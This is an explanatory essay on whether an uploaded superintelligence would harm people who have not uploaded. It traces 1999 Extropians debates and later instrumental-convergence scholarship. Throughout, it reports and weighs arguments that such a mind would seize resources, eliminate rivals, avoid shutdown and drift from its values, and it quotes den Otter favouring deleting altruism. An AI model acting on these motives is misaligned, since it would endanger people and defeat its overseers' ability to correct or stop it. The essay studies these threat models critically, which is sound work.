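# Would a newly uploaded superintelligence have reason to harm people who have not been uploaded?

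## The question and Stross's 1999 argument

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying a human mind into a computer, which nobody has done. A machine would scan a person's brain in enough detail for a program to simulate each small part, and the simulated parts together would behave as the brain does. The resulting mind is called an upload, though many writers call it a whole brain emulation. In some proposals, the scan destroys the original brain. In another, a surgeon replaces the living brain clump by clump with simulated tissue while the patient stays awake and confirms at each step that she notices no difference.

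Uploading is usually compared to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding what the program does, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who could model small units of brain tissue might copy a whole mind without a theory of how minds work. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if this ability arrived before human-level artificial intelligence, and thought a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads was possible. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. Some tie consciousness to biology, and others hold that any system with the right causal organisation has it. The answer makes little practical difference to people living alongside an upload, because even an unconscious copy that acted like its original would pursue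 goals and need computers to run on.

If an upload improved itself until it far surpassed every human, would it have reason to harm the biological people who had not uploaded? Members of the Extropians mailing list argued about this in 1999. Maxwell Tabarrok's *a double feature on the extropians* (2023) describes the Extropians as an online group of techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians, and counts Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the prominent members. In a thread titled "Uploads and betrayal", which ran from late November into December, list members debated whether people who planned to upload could trust one another. One contributor was the British writer Charlie Stross. Max More recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that Stross credited his years of reading the list for the ideas in his novel *Accelerando*. In the thread, Stross could see no reason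 for an uploaded mind to turn on everyone else, at least for some years.

### From upload to superintelligence

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An upload would start out as an ordinary person, with the memories and limits she had before uploading. Members of the list expected uploads to change quickly because of their speed and their ability to copy and modify themselves.

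Neurons work at a fixed pace, whereas a program runs as fast as its hardware allows. In *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, Eugene Leitl (1999) warned that life could hardly go on as before alongside a new player working a thousand to a million times faster than people. An upload would do a year of human thinking in just under nine hours at a thousandfold speed-up, and in about half a minute at a millionfold.

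In 1994, Hanson stressed the advantage of copying. A human expert takes decades to raise and train, but anyone with a spare computer could duplicate an uploaded expert in the time it takes to copy the file. If the upload is a good chip designer, a thousand computers could run a thousand copies, all able to work on the next computer.

Speed and numbers do not by themselves make a mind better at thinking. An upload would have to alter its own workings to do that. In *Re: Will Gods be Lonely?*, a message posted the day before Stross's, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he would do it. He would try to understand and upgrade himself, and keep a backup to start if his running mind decayed. Ideally he wanted three people inside the computer. Two would take turns editing each other's suspended code, so that both improved and gained experience of the work, while the third, an unmodified human mind, supervised.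 He added that any of the three would probably have the chance to "seize power".

If each improved version is also better at making improvements, the improvements compound. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, David Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion roughly as a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Uploading doesn't guarantee this. The porting comparison explains why engineers might copy a brain before they understood it. The first upload would understand it no better than they did, so it could run fast and make copies of itself but have little idea which of its hundred billion simulated neurons to change.

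A mind that runs a thousand times faster needs roughly a thousand times as many operations per second, and so do a thousand copies running at ordinary speed. Self-modification may require even more, since an upload has to test its changes on something. This is why the dispute about uploads' motives quickly became one about the supply of computers.

### Computronium and the Matrioshka brain

The list's word for that supply was "computronium", which Yudkowsky defined in the Extropians' online lexicon as matter turned into the most efficient computer physics allows. Leitl (2002) rejected this definition in *RE: Post Singularity Earth*. He traced the concept to the physicist Norman Margolus, whom the journal *Science* quoted in 1991 imagining a "computing crystal" in which every part takes part in the computation. Margolus had in mind a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that each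 update according to their neighbours' states, with components the size of atoms or molecules. Leitl took computronium to be a family of such designs in ordinary matter, none of which need be the best possible.

Stross used "computronium" more loosely than either man, to mean any matter turned into computers, and his argument works with that meaning. The first upload could start running when few or no atomic-scale machines exist. Its computronium might be whatever data centres people had already built.

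The Matrioshka brain is at the other end of the scale. Robert Bradbury, an American computer scientist and technology writer, named it on the list in July 1999 after nested Russian dolls. Earlier speculation had favoured the "Jupiter brain", a single computer as large as a planet. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called this idea obsolete. A computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all the power of a star, and if it were nearly solid it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

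His alternative spreads the machinery across nested shells around the star. The innermost shell computes with starlight and gives off waste heat. The next shell is cooler, so it can run on that heat, and it passes its own waste heat outward to a still cooler shell. Each shell is made of a different computing material, chosen to work well at that shell's temperature. Bradbury estimated that a single shell would use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, while the nested design might use 80 to 90 per cent.

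The outer shells have to be very large. A surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates power in proportion to its area times *T*⁴, so a shell at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area, and so four times the radius, to shed the same heat. Building on that scale takes planets' worth of material. The size also slows the machine's thinking as a whole, because signals between distant parts travel no faster than light. Bradbury (1999) accepted in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* that extra size brings diminishing returns.

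Bradbury estimated that a complete Matrioshka brain would have between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ times the thought capacity of the entire human population. This estimate deserves some caution, since he described his longer paper on the subject, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), as a collection of notes and not a formal presentation. But even if the estimate were a million times too high, the brain would still have at least a billion times humanity's capacity. Readers of the list had something like this in mind when Stross wrote to it.

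### The post of 29 November 1999

Stross joined a dispute over who would get ahead through uploading. A member posting as den Otter wanted a group of people to upload together so that none gained a lead. Yudkowsky asked how he would keep their upgrades perfectly synchronised, then offered to upload the group himself, start everyone at once and walk away, or to write an AI to do it. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, replied that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in the source code, so the group would still have to trust him. They still disagreed the following March, when Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, called synchronisation physically implausible and concluded that if uploading gave anyone a better chance of survival than AI, it could do so for only one human.

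Both men assumed that a mind with a large enough lead could do as it liked with everyone else. In *Re: Uploads and betrayal*, Stross (1999) said he was butting in late and found the whole framework of the debate disturbing. He first doubted that anyone yet knew enough to say whether uploading was possible, since the brain might be far more complex than the usual estimates assumed. He then asked why an uploaded superintelligence would want to act against people who had not yet uploaded.

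Stross argued that if the roboticist Hans Moravec was right in his book *Robot* about how much computing a human mind requires, uploads and biological people would have no immediate quarrel over resources. There would be "more than enough computronium to go round" until the superintelligences had elaborated themselves so far that they could use vastly more than one human mind could ever need. Stross insisted that this would take time. He therefore expected a "window of opportunity" between the first uploads and the point at which competition for computing began to affect unuploaded people. He thought it might well last many years, and he pointed to the time needed to convert the whole solar system into a Matrioshka brain as a guide to its length. He ended by asking where all the paranoia was coming from.

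In Stross's wording, the window opens when uploading becomes possible, which may be well before any upload is superintelligent, so it includes the years that uploads spend learning to improve themselves. Competition among superintelligences closes it, and Stross does not describe them fighting humans for computers. If unuploaded people are harmed, it is as bystanders, much as villagers might be when two mining companies race to dig up the same valley.

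Stross also did not expect the window to be pleasant for everybody. In the same thread on 9 December, he described a danger he took very seriously, that governments able to read and edit minds would end up adjusting citizens to make them fit in. He wrote that the resulting police state would make Nazi Germany "look like an anarchist's convention". In that scenario, human officials do the harm, whether or not computing is scarce.

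### The argument in four premises

Stross wrote a short message to a mailing list, and he did not set his reasoning out in steps. Laid out that way, it looks like this:

1. One uploaded mind needs little of the computing available.
2. Its demand for computing outgrows the supply slowly.
3. Converting the solar system into computers takes many years.
4. Until computing is scarce, an uploaded superintelligence has no other reason to harm unuploaded people.

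If all four hold, unuploaded people are safe from uploaded superintelligences for as long as the abundance lasts.

Stross relies on Moravec for premise 1, which describes only the starting point. A single upload at ordinary speed could need few resources even if a million fast copies of it needed many. Premise 2 covers what happens next. Stross states emphatically that growth takes time, but he gives no rate.

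Premise 3 is hard to place because slow construction could either lengthen or shorten the window. If the window closes when the builders reach the Earth or begin to block its sunlight, slow construction keeps it open longer. But slow construction also means that new computers arrive slowly, and if uploads multiply faster than the computers do, computing runs short while most of the solar system is still untouched. Stross seems to have had the reassuring case in mind, in which a superintelligence cannot grow to the size of a solar system before it has built the hardware to hold itself. That is true, but there could still be a shortage of computing along the way.

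Premise 4 appears nowhere in the post. Without it, the other three show only that there will be no early fight over computing. They do not rule out an attack for another reason, such as fear that people will switch the superintelligence off, or an old grudge. Stross considers only competition for resources, and concludes from its absence that the pessimists are being paranoid. A sympathetic reader could say that he was asking a question and leaving them to name another motive. That is a fair way to argue on a mailing list, but it leaves the premise unsupported.

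Stross claimed only that an uploaded superintelligence would lack one particular motive to harm unuploaded people, and only for a limited time. His argument doesn't show that it would never have a motive, or even that it would have none during that time. Nor does it show that unuploaded people would survive afterward. Similarly, a newcomer to a village with a deep well has no reason to fight his neighbours over water while the well is full, even if he drinks a little more every year. He might still want their land, and he might fight them over water once the well runs dry.

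Stross argues only that a superintelligence would have no motive to harm people yet. To show that it would never have one, he would have to explain what a superintelligence wants, and he doesn't. His phrase "not-yet-uploaded people" is at most a hint about how people might survive after the window. If everyone uploaded while computing was plentiful, nobody would be left outside when it ran short. But he doesn't say that everyone would upload, and some people would surely refuse. He also doesn't say what the window is an opportunity for.

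Even Stross's modest claim conflicted with views already expressed on the list. That summer Leitl had remarked that the atoms of a human body could do far more if something rearranged them properly, a passage Bradbury replied to on 30 July 1999. Den Otter, whom Yudkowsky quoted on 1 August, could not see why a mind able to remake itself at will would ever need peers.

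## Why a superintelligence might harm people it does not hate

Leitl made his remark about atoms after another list member asked why a superintelligence would waste the diversity of human beings just to get raw material for computronium. In the exchange, which Bradbury quoted, Leitl replied that the rearranged atoms "could crank a lot more of diversity". He called this "the rational agenda" for whatever devoured the humans.

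Leitl argued that a superintelligence that valued diversity might do better by replacing people than by keeping them, which the questioner had assumed it would do. The same matter could support more varied activity at a higher speed. People would be safe from this reasoning only if the superintelligence cared about them in particular, and not just about some quality that other arrangements of matter could have more of.

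A superintelligence would gain little from people's atoms alone. The six billion people alive in 1999, at sixty kilograms each, weighed less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. Even Bradbury, who accepted the point about atoms, doubted that a mind with a star's power at its disposal would bother. But people also need farmland, water, sunlight and a tolerable climate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom noted that people's atoms are conveniently located, then added that people depend on "many more local resources". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage. Most of the material gain from harming people would come from taking the resources that keep them alive.

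### Removing possible rivals

Den Otter's argument would apply even if human bodies and fields were worthless. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 28 July 1999, den Otter saw no rational reason for a superintelligence to "allow or create competition". He argued that natural selection gave humans altruism, bonding and honour because they are weak and need one another. He thought a superintelligence able to look after itself would have no use for these traits and could delete them. It would then regard people as "annoying microbes which can spawn competition".

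Den Otter expected humans to make something that could compete with a superintelligence, not to compete with it themselves. People who have uploaded one mind can upload another, and the second might catch up with the first. He was arguing mainly against building an AI, but Yudkowsky answered that the reasoning applied equally to an uploaded human, and that selfishness was itself a human emotion.

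On 1 August, den Otter made his reasoning more general. He conceded that survival was only an auxiliary goal, but said it "must always be included", since a mind has to exist to do anything else. By March 2000 he was arguing that a mind needs control over its surroundings to survive, and the more the better. It has by definition less control over other intelligent beings, he reasoned, so it must study them and rank them by the threat and the benefit they bring. He allowed exceptions for beings who would always agree with it, and for "evolutionary dead-ends" that were certain to remain insignificant.

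The argument supports a weaker conclusion than den Otter wanted. A mind that ranks its neighbours by benefit as well as threat may find some of them worth keeping. Wanting to survive also doesn't commit anyone to total control. Most people want to live, and they tolerate the danger from millions of strangers who drive cars. How far a mind should go depends on how dangerous its neighbours are and what it would have to risk or give up to get rid of them. Still, unuploaded people would hardly qualify for den Otter's exemption for the insignificant, since den Otter was himself unuploaded and was planning to become a superintelligence.

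### Harm in passing

A builder who digs foundations through an ants' nest kills ants without fearing them or wanting anything from them. Den Otter used ants to show how little a superintelligence would respect humans. But the comparison fits accidental harm better than it fits his own argument, that a superintelligence would harm people to stop them from building a rival, because nobody kills ants for that reason.

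A superintelligence could do the same to people by changing the places they live in. Amadori and colleagues, who survey expert opinion about AI, cite suggestions that a machine might take over the electricity grid, cover the land with data centres, or capture the Sun's light. Their sources discuss artificial minds, but crops would also fail if an uploaded mind blocked the sunlight. If the builders of a Matrioshka brain put its inner shells between the Sun and the Earth, the shells would intercept sunlight before it reached us. Bradbury thought the Earth was more likely to be destroyed because it blocked a communication laser than because anyone wanted to turn people into computronium.

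The line between taking from people and harming them as a side effect is not sharp. A mind that seizes farmland takes it from somebody, while a mind that builds collectors near the Sun is like a farmer who dams a river without considering the people downstream. In both cases the superintelligence may know what will happen. The difference is that the dam would be just as useful to the farmer if nobody lived downstream.

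### The general argument

Leitl and den Otter each described what a superintelligence would want, and Yudkowsky could fairly ask how they knew. Later writers tried to predict its behaviour without knowing its goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces their idea with a traveller who finds a structure of giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. She can't tell what it is for, but she would guess that somebody built it for a purpose, because power cables are useful for making almost anything. Similarly, some means might be useful for almost any goal, so one could expect an intelligent mind to adopt them even if one didn't know what its goal was.

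Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* attributes this view to Steve Omohundro, writing in 2008, and to Bostrom. Both expected a superintelligence to want to survive, keep its desires unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that achieving these aims would raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue them. He later gave the example of a machine that wants only to calculate pi. More matter would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to gather matter without limit and to eliminate threats. Bostrom observed that people are certainly matter and might be threats, so the example contains both Leitl's argument and den Otter's.

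To reach a prediction about people's fate, the argument needs five premises:

1. The mind has goals and is good at finding means to them.
2. Its intelligence does not by itself give it goals that would protect people.
3. Resources and safety from interference help with most goals.
4. Because they help, most such minds will pursue them.
5. Most such minds will pursue them far enough to ruin or kill everyone else.

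Bostrom calls the idea behind premise 2 the orthogonality thesis. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about artificial agents, but the premises don't exclude uploads. Premise 1 is easier to accept for an upload than for a machine, since people plainly have goals. Premise 2 matters less, because an upload starts with a particular person's goals. The upload's projects would benefit from computers and a long life as much as a machine's would.

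### Useful to have, worth pursuing

The philosophers who criticise the argument mostly dispute the inferences that follow premise 3, rather than the premise itself. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, yet he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it would take, the chance of success and the alternatives.

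Some people have replied to Gallow that anything a superintelligence did would have smaller drawbacks for it. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the agent's desires. This is true of the time an action takes, since even a very clever mind might hate to spend an hour on conquest, but not of the risk of failure, which greater ability ought to reduce.

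Gallow then tests the prediction mathematically. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Let *D*(*W*) be how well a possible world *W* satisfies her, and *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) the probability of that world if she performs act *A*. The expected utility of *A* is the sum of *P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) × *D*(*W*) over all worlds, and she prefers *A* to *B* when this difference is positive:

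Σ [*P*<sub>A</sub>(*W*) − *P*<sub>B</sub>(*W*)] × *D*(*W*)

Gallow assumes that *D* has the same average for every world, that it is equally likely to fall above or below that average, and that how much the superintelligence likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. The terms in square brackets add up to zero, so the average drops out. The remainder is as likely to be positive as negative. If *A* is exterminating humanity and *B* is leaving it alone, a superintelligence with random desires is as likely to prefer one as the other.

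When an agent with random desires has three or more acts to choose from, some biases appear. On a slightly stronger assumption about how the desires vary, she leans towards acts with predictable results. An act with one certain outcome tends to rank very high or very low, while the value of an act that might lead to any of a hundred worlds averages out, so it is seldom her top choice. She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. Finally, she leans towards acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others, today's prize will be her favourite only one time in five.

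Gallow denies that preferring to have more choices amounts to preferring to survive. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and she faces the same decision again each time she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible futures. The example works only because the safe option ends her choices. In most real situations death ends them instead, so an agent who prefers more choices would also prefer to survive. This is consistent with Gallow's broader point that everything depends on the particular decision.

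Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. But they are not very reassuring either, since he calculates that an agent with random desires and four available acts has at least a one-in-eight chance of choosing any given act. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

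Tarsney also defends part of the original argument. He treats power as the range of outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that an agent could bring about. If whatever would happen if the agent died could also happen if it lived and did nothing, then staying alive can never leave it with worse prospects, whatever outcomes it prefers. This is compatible with Gallow's view because the two let the agent care about different things. Tarsney's agent cares only about outcomes, while Gallow's may also dislike having done something, so she might prefer not to have seized power even if power would get her what she wants. An upload probably falls between them, since most people care about both results and what they did to get them.

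Tarsney proves that his result has limits. Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and no general measure of power determines which of the resulting positions an agent will prefer. An agent satisfied by nearly any outcome wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent satisfied by almost nothing wants a better chance at the few outcomes it likes. He finds the argument much more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything suits almost every goal. Even then, the agent may hold back if its prospects without such power are already very good or if the attempt would require sacrificing a great deal. This case fits a lone upload far ahead of everyone else, but not one upload among many rivals. Tarsney does not settle how far one agent's power must come at others' expense.

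Thorstad (2026) challenges the last premise in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show both that a mind wants power and that it cares too little about the consequences to stop short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

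Thorstad gives special attention to a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It implies that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour avoiding shutdown, because a machine that has shut down has no further options. Thorstad adds Dreamland to the model, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the machine can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most machines would go there. So either engineers could make dangerous machines safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting options is a poor way to predict what a machine will do. This is a good objection to the theorem, but it is weaker against Leitl, whose argument doesn't count options and only requires that the superintelligence have a use for matter.

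Southan, Ward and Semler dispute only the goal-preservation item on Bostrom's list. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an upload with no other reason to fear people who might edit its mind would have one less motive to fight them. It would still have a reason to fear deletion.

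*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that assumes nothing about how goals are distributed. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of a pressure but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

Even if the critics are right, a superintelligence would usually have some reason to want more resources and fewer threats, and harming people could sometimes achieve both. But nobody has shown that these reasons would outweigh every other consideration.

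### A decision rule

Deliberate harm pays, by the superintelligence's own standards, when

*g* + *s* > *c* + *v*

The letter *g* stands for the resources the mind gains beyond what it could get from the next-best source. If it can have an equally good asteroid for the same effort, it gains nothing by taking a town.

The danger the attack removes, *s*, depends on how much the attack lowers the chance that people will switch the mind off or create a rival, and on how much the mind would lose if they did.

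The downside of acting is *c*, which includes the effort, the chance of failure, the loss of whatever people were doing for the mind, and the reaction of anyone who takes their side. Den Otter relied on *c* when he recommended uploading many people together. He expected the altruists among them to protect ordinary humans, and thought the others probably wouldn't risk a lethal conflict over the matter.

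The variable *v* is the value the mind places on the people. It covers affection, moral principle, curiosity and Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank. If the mind hates people, *v* is negative, and if it is indifferent, *v* is zero. Even a mind that is quite fond of people may find that the left side of the rule is larger. Some minds would refuse to trade lives for any amount of resources, and for them *v* has no upper limit.

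The early abundance that Stross expected lowers *g*. Suppose that *c* is 3 and *v* is 2, on whatever scale the mind uses. If people's resources are worth 10 to the mind and removing the danger they pose is worth 1, it has reason to harm them, because 10 + 1 is more than 3 + 2. If abundance reduces the 10 to 0, the mind leaves them alone, because 1 is less than 5. But if removing the danger is worth 8, the mind still has reason to attack when *g* is 0, because 8 is more than 5.

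Nothing in Stross's post lowers *s*, because people can unplug the superintelligence or upload a rival however many spare computers there are. Abundant, cheap computers might even raise *s*, because a rival would need computers too and could get them more easily. A large *s* might still not lead to an attack, since attacking has its own risks.

The rule does not cover side effects, because the mind can harm people without considering whether it would gain from doing so. When it chooses between ways of doing something else, it will take a harmful one whenever a harmless one would use more than *v* in extra resources. Having plenty of other sites and materials helps to some extent, because the mind can then often go around people using few extra resources. But if *v* is zero, it won't use even slightly more resources to spare them.

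## Whether having been human would restrain it

In the decision rule, *v* is the value a superintelligence places on unuploaded people. An upload's *v* would start from how much the original person cared about others. If the copy is faithful, a woman who loves her brother before the scan would still love him afterwards, even if he has not been uploaded.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) bases a case for safety on an upload's attachments to particular people. Its author expects a typical upload to care at least a little about its original, if she survives the scan. An upload that became more powerful than everyone else would therefore protect her, and would not want itself or any successor to take her apart for atoms without her consent. Both would still want to protect the same family and friends. The author allows for exceptions, such as an upload that has been tortured, or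 one that goes insane from running ten thousand times faster than everything around it.

The expectation that an upload would still care about people rests mostly on introspection by someone who has not been uploaded. But it is reasonable, because a faithful copy would need some cause to stop caring, and copying alone doesn't supply one. It is harder to say how many people the upload would care about. Few of us have more than a hundred friends and relatives whom we would go to great lengths to protect. Everyone else would have to rely on the upload's own conscience, or on its friends and relatives caring what happened to strangers.

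In March 1999, Yudkowsky asked den Otter whether he would kill off his fellow humans if his self survived the upgrade, clearly expecting him to say no. Yudkowsky concluded that there was effectively no chance that some people would become superintelligent with their selves intact while the rest died. But he added that if superintelligent AIs turned out to be hostile, upgraded humans almost certainly would too. He called the result a "snake-pit", in which everyone hoping to upload would have reason to sabotage everyone else.

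### Unchecked power

Someone can have human values without caring about other humans. Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who had human desires but served the people of Russia very badly. Dearnaley accepts that most people have a working conscience, apart from the few per cent who are psychopaths, but people still had to invent locks and law enforcement.

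It is hard to tell how much of people's good behaviour comes from conscience and how much from fear of the police. In the decision rule, the police raise *c*, the downside of acting, so even a person with a very low *v* can live without harming anybody. An upload that the police could not arrest would have little besides *v* to restrain it.

Dearnaley's evidence about what happens then comes from autocrats, very few of whom have looked after their citizens. He admits that autocrats may be a biased sample. People who fight their way to power are probably more ruthless than average, but a race to upload first might well attract the same sort of people.

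Dearnaley doubts that an uploaded tyrant would leave other people alone and settle for a virtual palace with virtual servants, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and they want everyone to live as they think people should. But these are reasons to rule people, and a ruler needs subjects. Stalin killed millions and still wanted a country to govern. The record of autocrats is therefore better evidence that an uploaded tyrant would oppress people than that it would exterminate them.

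### Den Otter and Yudkowsky on altruism

Den Otter expected his own upgraded mind to go beyond corruption and delete its altruism, and the prospect didn't bother him. He said he had changed a great deal since he was two, or twelve, and still considered himself the same person.

In his reply of 28 July 1999, Yudkowsky asked why the same mind would keep its selfishness, which he considered as arbitrary as honour. He also claimed that altruism is the default for an intelligent mind, while selfishness takes extra machinery. By altruism he meant doing what is right, with or without warm feelings. A selfish mind has to treat one being as special merely because that being is itself, and he thought a rational mind would stop doing so.

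Yudkowsky's question is a good reply to den Otter, who imagines a mind that deletes its human traits but stops at the one he wants to keep. The claim about altruism is much weaker. A mind that treats nobody as special might help everyone, but it might also help nobody and do something unrelated, such as calculating pi. A mind without selfish feelings would also still have an instrumental reason to survive, which is the argument den Otter fell back on a few days later.

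Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%, and told den Otter he might as well flip a coin as ask him. He was unsure partly because Earth had been neither consumed nor helped. A superintelligence from an older civilisation should already have consumed the planet if such minds wanted matter, or sent robots if they wanted to help younger species.

Yudkowsky still preferred AI to uploading. He gave den Otter at most a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload, and AI at least a 10% chance of being benevolent, which made AI the better bet by a factor of ten. Den Otter objected that nobody would step into a machine that killed its passengers nine times out of ten. He added that thousands of people could upload together, which he thought would give everyone a better than 10% chance of survival. Yudkowsky didn't believe in synchronised uploading, so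 he still saw a choice between 10% and 1%. He wrote that even from a strictly selfish standpoint he would "rather trust an AI than *me*", because human minds are messy and can't tolerate changes to their architecture.

Den Otter argued for the opposite preference the following March, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted, on the grounds that a person can outsmart other uploads, or understand them and make deals with them, but can do none of this with a superintelligent AI. This may be true for someone who has uploaded and kept pace with the others. It doesn't help people who haven't uploaded, because they could no more outsmart a superintelligent upload than a superintelligent AI.

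Yudkowsky later gave up his optimism about AI. In essays from 2008 he called it a serious mistake to have believed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they predict that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone. But his reasons for distrusting an upgraded human never depended on his trust in AI, so they need a separate answer.

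### Damage and drift

An upload that loves its brother has a reason to preserve that love when it edits itself, since a version that didn't love him would not look after him. But even if it wants to keep its values, it could still lose them if it can't tell which edits would change them.

An upload that damaged its own conscience by mistake might not notice. Yudkowsky gave the example of anosognosia, a condition that can follow damage to the right side of the brain. A patient with a paralysed left arm doesn't know that it is paralysed, explains away her failure to move it, and gets angry with anyone who tells her otherwise. The upload might similarly feel well and have a convincing explanation for what it was doing.

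Yudkowsky had changed a good deal by studying his own mind, and he told den Otter that the same process would put den Otter's personality through a shredder. If the changes came gradually, new habits of mind would replace the old ones, and the result might well be another Yudkowsky. If several changes came at once, he saw a serious risk of insanity. Either way, he didn't know what den Otter would want afterwards. He also thought the fear of making a mistake might be one of the first emotions to disappear. Practice at changing how he thought had made him less anxious about changing other things.

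An upload that repeatedly edits itself could lose its concern for unuploaded people through many small changes. Suppose each new version keeps 99% of the previous version's concern. After a hundred versions about 37% is left, and after five hundred less than 1%. Real drift would probably be less regular, and might sometimes increase the concern. The upload could guard against drift by comparing each version with the original rather than with the previous one. But it would have to want to make the comparison, and to side with the original when the two disagreed.

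Uploads could drift even without editing themselves. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* accepts that a one-time upload would tend to grow apart from its original, and would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted. Speed makes this worse, because at a thousand times human speed, a weekend away from the family would feel like five and a half years, and a one-minute phone call like nearly seventeen hours. People do stay attached to those they rarely see, but nobody has had to do so while thinking a thousand times faster than them.

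The upload may not be a faithful copy of the person. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), scientists know fairly well how neurons pass on signals, but not how the connections between neurons change over hours and days. Those changes are quite sensitive to small chemical differences. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. An upload with slightly wrong rules for these changes might be recognisably the same person with a different personality, or might be "effectively drunk or insane".

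Engineers could fill the gaps in their knowledge by training a program to reproduce the right behaviour. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* warns that this would make the copy partly inhuman. The copy might behave just like a person for thirty seconds at a time, and friends who interviewed it on the first day would notice nothing wrong. But it could slowly diverge as it learned from experience in ways that no human does.

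### Selection among copies

A population's values can change even if no member changes its mind, because some members leave more copies than others. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what would happen if uploads had to compete for the hardware they run on.

An upload that doesn't mind deletion has a large advantage. Its owners can save it when it is rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards, so all the work is done by an upload at its best. They can also test different training or software changes on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. An upload that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

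Shulman therefore expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He gives the example of two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could soon replace its lost members, so it would regard their deaths much like the deletions of copies that happen every working day. The retaliation could also kill unuploaded people living nearby, who could not be replaced in this way.

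This process rewards neither cruelty nor affection toward humans. If some uploads turn down profitable work because it would poison a river, those that accept it can afford more copies. Shulman adds that competition could force uploads to adopt changes that made them more productive but risked insanity or altered values. He thinks this might eventually produce a population that earlier humans and uploads would have considered worthless.

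The same techniques could also hold values steady. If each copy works only briefly before a fresh copy of the same saved mind replaces it, none lives long enough for its values to drift. Shulman suggests that such copies could staff a police force that never changed its loyalties, or joint teams that inspected rival powers for treaty breaches. They could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. He recommends selecting and testing the earliest uploads with great care, so that whatever lasts begins with a decent person.

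### Who goes first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose a procedure for choosing the first person to upload, based partly on how NASA chose its first astronauts. Candidates would be volunteers between 21 and 65. The researchers would exclude themselves, their families, and anyone with a significant brain injury, a conviction for violent crime, or one of several psychiatric diagnoses, including narcissistic and antisocial personality disorder. They would look for people who are happy with their lives, charitable and not much interested in power.

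Candidates who got through a long and deliberately tedious set of tests would then live with one another and the research team for as long as the project could afford. The researchers could watch how the candidates normally behaved, and the candidates would have time to change their minds. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them went rogue.

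All this would probably raise *v* at the start, and living with candidates for months should reveal more than an interview would. But the tests measure how people behave when they have roughly the same power as those around them, and the researchers need to know how they would behave with vastly more. A team helps only while its members can still restrain one another, so they would have to keep their upgrades synchronised, which is the problem den Otter raised. Feygin and colleagues themselves think it very likely that an immortal mind would turn malicious at some point. If they are right, careful selection would only delay this.

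The procedure also depends on someone responsible choosing who is uploaded first. Den Otter intended to be among the first, once the method had been tested on animals and then on people, preferably ones who didn't grasp its potential. Yudkowsky thought the danger might affect who went first. He expected the first uploads to be more like suicide volunteers, and told den Otter that if they were charitable people, it would be much safer to go second. People do take such risks for others, but someone who is dying or badly wants power might take them too.

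### Uploads compared with designed AI

Writers on AI safety have recently returned to the choice Yudkowsky made in 1999. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* defends uploads and argues that it may be very hard to make a smarter agent that shares a person's goals without building it around a copy of that person. Its author has seen no other convincing plan and proposes training a program to imitate one particular person with the help of recordings from that person's brain.

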